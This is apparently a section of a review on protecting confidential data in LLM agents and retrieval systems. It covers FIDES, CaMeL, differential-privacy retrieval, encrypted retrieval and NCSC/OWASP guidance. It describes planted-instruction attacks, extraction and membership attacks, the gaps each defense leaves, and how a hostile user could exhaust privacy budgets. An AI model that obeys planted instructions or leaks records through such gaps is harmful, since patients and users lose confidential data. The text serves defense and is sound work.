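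Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that exposes AI agents to planted instructions. FIDES stopped every attack when it had suitable rules, but attacks succeeded against all the designs they tested, including FIDES, when the checks were turned off.

When no rules were enforced, FIDES's extra steps led it to complete 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic agent. With the rules enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1, a model trained to reason before answering. The rules presumably blocked the basic agent more often. Neither comparison measures how many completed tasks an operator would lose by using FIDES with its rules instead of an agent with no protection.

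CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, has the model write its plan as a small program in a restricted form of Python. A separate layer of software then checks each tool call against where the data came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with a sandbox, which allows or blocks a whole channel. A sandbox that permits email will also permit a plausible email full of patient records, whereas CaMeL can block that message and let others through. The paper also criticizes CaMeL's use of Python, because the language's flexible features make it hard to prove in advance where data can go.

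FIDES prevents only direct transfers of data. Suppose the assistant emails the pharmacy only when a patient takes a certain drug. Anyone who sees that it sent an email learns that the patient takes the drug, even without reading the message. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would block almost every outward action after the assistant had read anything confidential. They also leave out side channels such as timing.

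Their design assumes that the user is trustworthy, and its basic form doesn't check the answers the user receives. It therefore protects the nurse's data from the stranger but wouldn't stop the extraction attacks in *LeakDojo*, where the user is the attacker. An operator who faces both threats also needs permission checks.

### Limiting the effect of any one document

Permission checks either give a user a document or withhold it. Differential privacy lets every user get answers that draw on the whole collection, but limits how much an answer can depend on any one document. VaultGemma applied differential privacy to training, and Prϵϵmpt applied a variant of it to individual numbers in a prompt.

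Let D be a collection and D′ the same collection with one document added or removed. A system M is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is an extra allowance of at most 0.001 in the RAG systems discussed here. If δ is zero and ε is 1, adding or removing a document can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e, about 2.7.

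The next table shows what this means for Maria Keller. The third column is for an answer that would have a 1% chance of appearing without her record. The last column is for an observer who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that her record is in the collection.

| ε | Largest factor | Highest chance with her record | Best chance of guessing whether it is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
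| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.995% |

These are worst cases. A system with ε = 10 may leak very little in practice, but the guarantee alone excludes almost nothing.

*From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026) describes DPSparseVoteRAG, a system that applies differential privacy to retrieval. It randomly divides the retrieved documents into groups and runs the model once on each group. Each run votes on the next token of the answer, and the system adds noise before picking the winner. To save privacy budget, it holds a private vote only when the documents seem to change which token the model would choose.

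A drug that appears in many pancreatitis records gets many votes. Maria Keller's job loss appears in one record, so it can affect only one group's vote, and the noise hides that vote. For the same reason, the system can't reliably tell the nurse which medication Keller takes. Differential privacy suits questions about patients in general, but a nurse who looks after one patient needs permission to read that patient's record.

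*Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (2026) measured protection and loss of quality on a collection of company emails, using GPT-2 as the model and an attacker who repeated requests. It used perplexity to measure text quality, with lower values meaning better text.

| System | Perplexity | Items leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Model without documents | 3.31 | 0 |
| Documents without protection | 2.87 | 13 |
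| DPSparseVoteRAG, ε = 1 | 42.17 | 0 |
| DPSparseVoteRAG, ε = 5 | 4.22 | 0 |
| DPSparseVoteRAG, ε = 10 | 2.96 | 0 |
| DPSparseVoteRAG, ε = 20 | 2.83 | 2 |

At ε = 5 and below, the operator would have done better to leave the documents out. At ε = 10, the system kept most of the benefit and leaked nothing in this test, although the formal guarantee is weak. GPT-2 is old, so the exact trade-off may differ with current models. Zhang reports a similar pattern from the original study of the system, which needed an ε of at least 10 to beat a model without documents in most cases.

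### How repeated questions use up the budget

The values of ε add up over several answers. If each answer has ε = 10, a hundred answers have a combined ε of up to 1,000. At ε = 10 per answer, according to Zhang, even the tightest general formula lowers that total by less than 0.001. There are two main ways to avoid this growth:

| What the budget covers | ε after 1 answer | ε after 100 answers | Consequence |
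|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer | 10 | 1,000 | The guarantee becomes meaningless |
| Each document, for one question only | 10 | 10 | The system runs out of useful documents |
| An artificial copy of the collection, made once | 10 | 10 | Details lost in the copy are lost for every question |

*Private-RAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) develops the second approach. Its system, MURAG, gives every document its own privacy budget and draws on that budget only when the document is relevant enough to a question. When the budget runs out, the system stops using that document. In the main tests, the system could use each document for only one question.

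MURAG and a variant were tested on three models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. At a total ε of 10, they answered sets of at least 100 questions, in most cases more accurately than the same models without documents. Adding up the privacy loss from each answer separately required a total ε of more than 1,000 to do as well.

The variant, MURAG-ADA, uses part of the privacy budget to choose a relevance cutoff for each question. The table shows how many of the documents it retrieved were among the 50 most relevant in the collection. The unrelated set had 100 general-knowledge questions, and the related set had 400 questions in 100 linked series.

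| Relevance cutoff | Unrelated questions | Related questions |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every question (MURAG) | 78.8% | 17.6% |
| Chosen privately for each question (MURAG-ADA) | 92.6% | 40.7% |
| Chosen for each question without privacy | 99.4% | 43.5% |

In the last row, the share falls from 99.4% to 43.5% when the questions overlap, even with an ideal cutoff, presumably because earlier questions have already used up the best documents. If someone asks the same question repeatedly, the first answer may be the only good one. In a hospital, a few questions about pancreatitis could use up the most useful records for everyone, and a hostile user could do this on purpose. Wu and colleagues suggest letting the system reuse its earlier answers as documents, which requires no additional budget.

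Allowing each document to serve five questions improved the answers but multiplied the total ε by five. Wu and colleagues also tested the membership attack by Naseh and colleagues on medical conversations. MURAG and its variant reduced the attack's AUC from about 0.6 to about 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing. The improvement was small because the attack was already weak on this collection, whereas Naseh and colleagues had reported AUCs above 0.9 on other texts.

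As with VaultGemma, the guarantee doesn't extend to people. Zhang calculates that for a patient with 20 records, a document-level ε of 10 becomes a limit of up to 200. Showing sources breaks the guarantee completely. A record that isn't in the collection can't appear as a source. If adding it makes it certain to appear, the probability of seeing it rises from zero to 100%, which no value of ε allows. An assistant with this kind of protection therefore can't show clinicians the original records behind its answer.

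### Encrypted documents

*Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou, Feng and Yang, 2025) provides a weaker guarantee than its title suggests. Its system, SAG, encrypts each user's private chunks and vectors before storing them. When the user logs in and asks a question, SAG decrypts that data, searches it together with a public collection, and gives the best matches to the language model as unencrypted text.

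The proof covers an attacker who has only the stored data, such as someone who steals a copy of the database. It assumes that the keys and calculations are safe inside trusted hardware, a protected part of the processor. Under these conditions, the attacker learns practically nothing from the encrypted text. The encryption also prevents anyone from reconstructing documents from stolen vectors, the risk that OWASP describes.

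Zhou and colleagues report that ten leakage attacks on four document collections never succeeded. Most of these attacks work by asking the system questions. They failed because the attackers couldn't log in as the user, so the system searched only public documents for them. An ordinary permission check would have the same effect without encryption.

The proof doesn't cover a user who is allowed to decrypt the records, or an instruction planted in an email that the assistant reads for that user. SAG also decrypts a user's entire private collection before searching it, so each request takes more computation as the collection grows. Separate keys for each user suit personal files better than shared ones, such as a patient record that several nurses use. Zhou and colleagues say their design may be less effective with shared indexes.

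### What official guidance recommends

David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that language models don't separate instructions from data, so it may never be possible to fully prevent planted instructions. He advises developers to focus on fixed safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, rather than only trying to keep malicious text away from the model.

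David C is wary of filters that block known phrases, since attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. He is also wary of any product whose vendor claims it can "stop" these attacks, but he accepts marking outside text as a way to make them harder. He repeats a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have only the stranger's access, so it couldn't open patient records. This is stricter than FIDES and would prevent many of the tasks people want an email assistant to do.

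OWASP's advice has a similar emphasis but doesn't rank the defenses as clearly. Its 2025 list of measures against disclosure starts with sanitization, followed by least privilege, the principle that each user and process should have access only to the data it needs. Noise and encryption come further down. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that sensitive information disclosure ranks second in OWASP's 2026 list of risks, behind prompt injection. In its announcement of that edition, OWASP (2026) quotes the list's founder, Steve Wilson, who recommends "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and enforcing limits on what it can access, decide and do.

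Other guidance treats filters as one of several defenses. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man's *Artificial intelligence sensitive information disclosure* says a model should have access only to the data its user may see, and tells operators to combine output checks with other controls. Google's Android Developers guide *Prevent sensitive information disclosure* recommends sanitizing data, limiting the model's access and filtering its answers, without making any one of these the main defense.

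The NCSC also recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries and early failures may reveal the attack. David C writes that a language model may be unsuitable if an organization can't tolerate the risk that remains after these measures.
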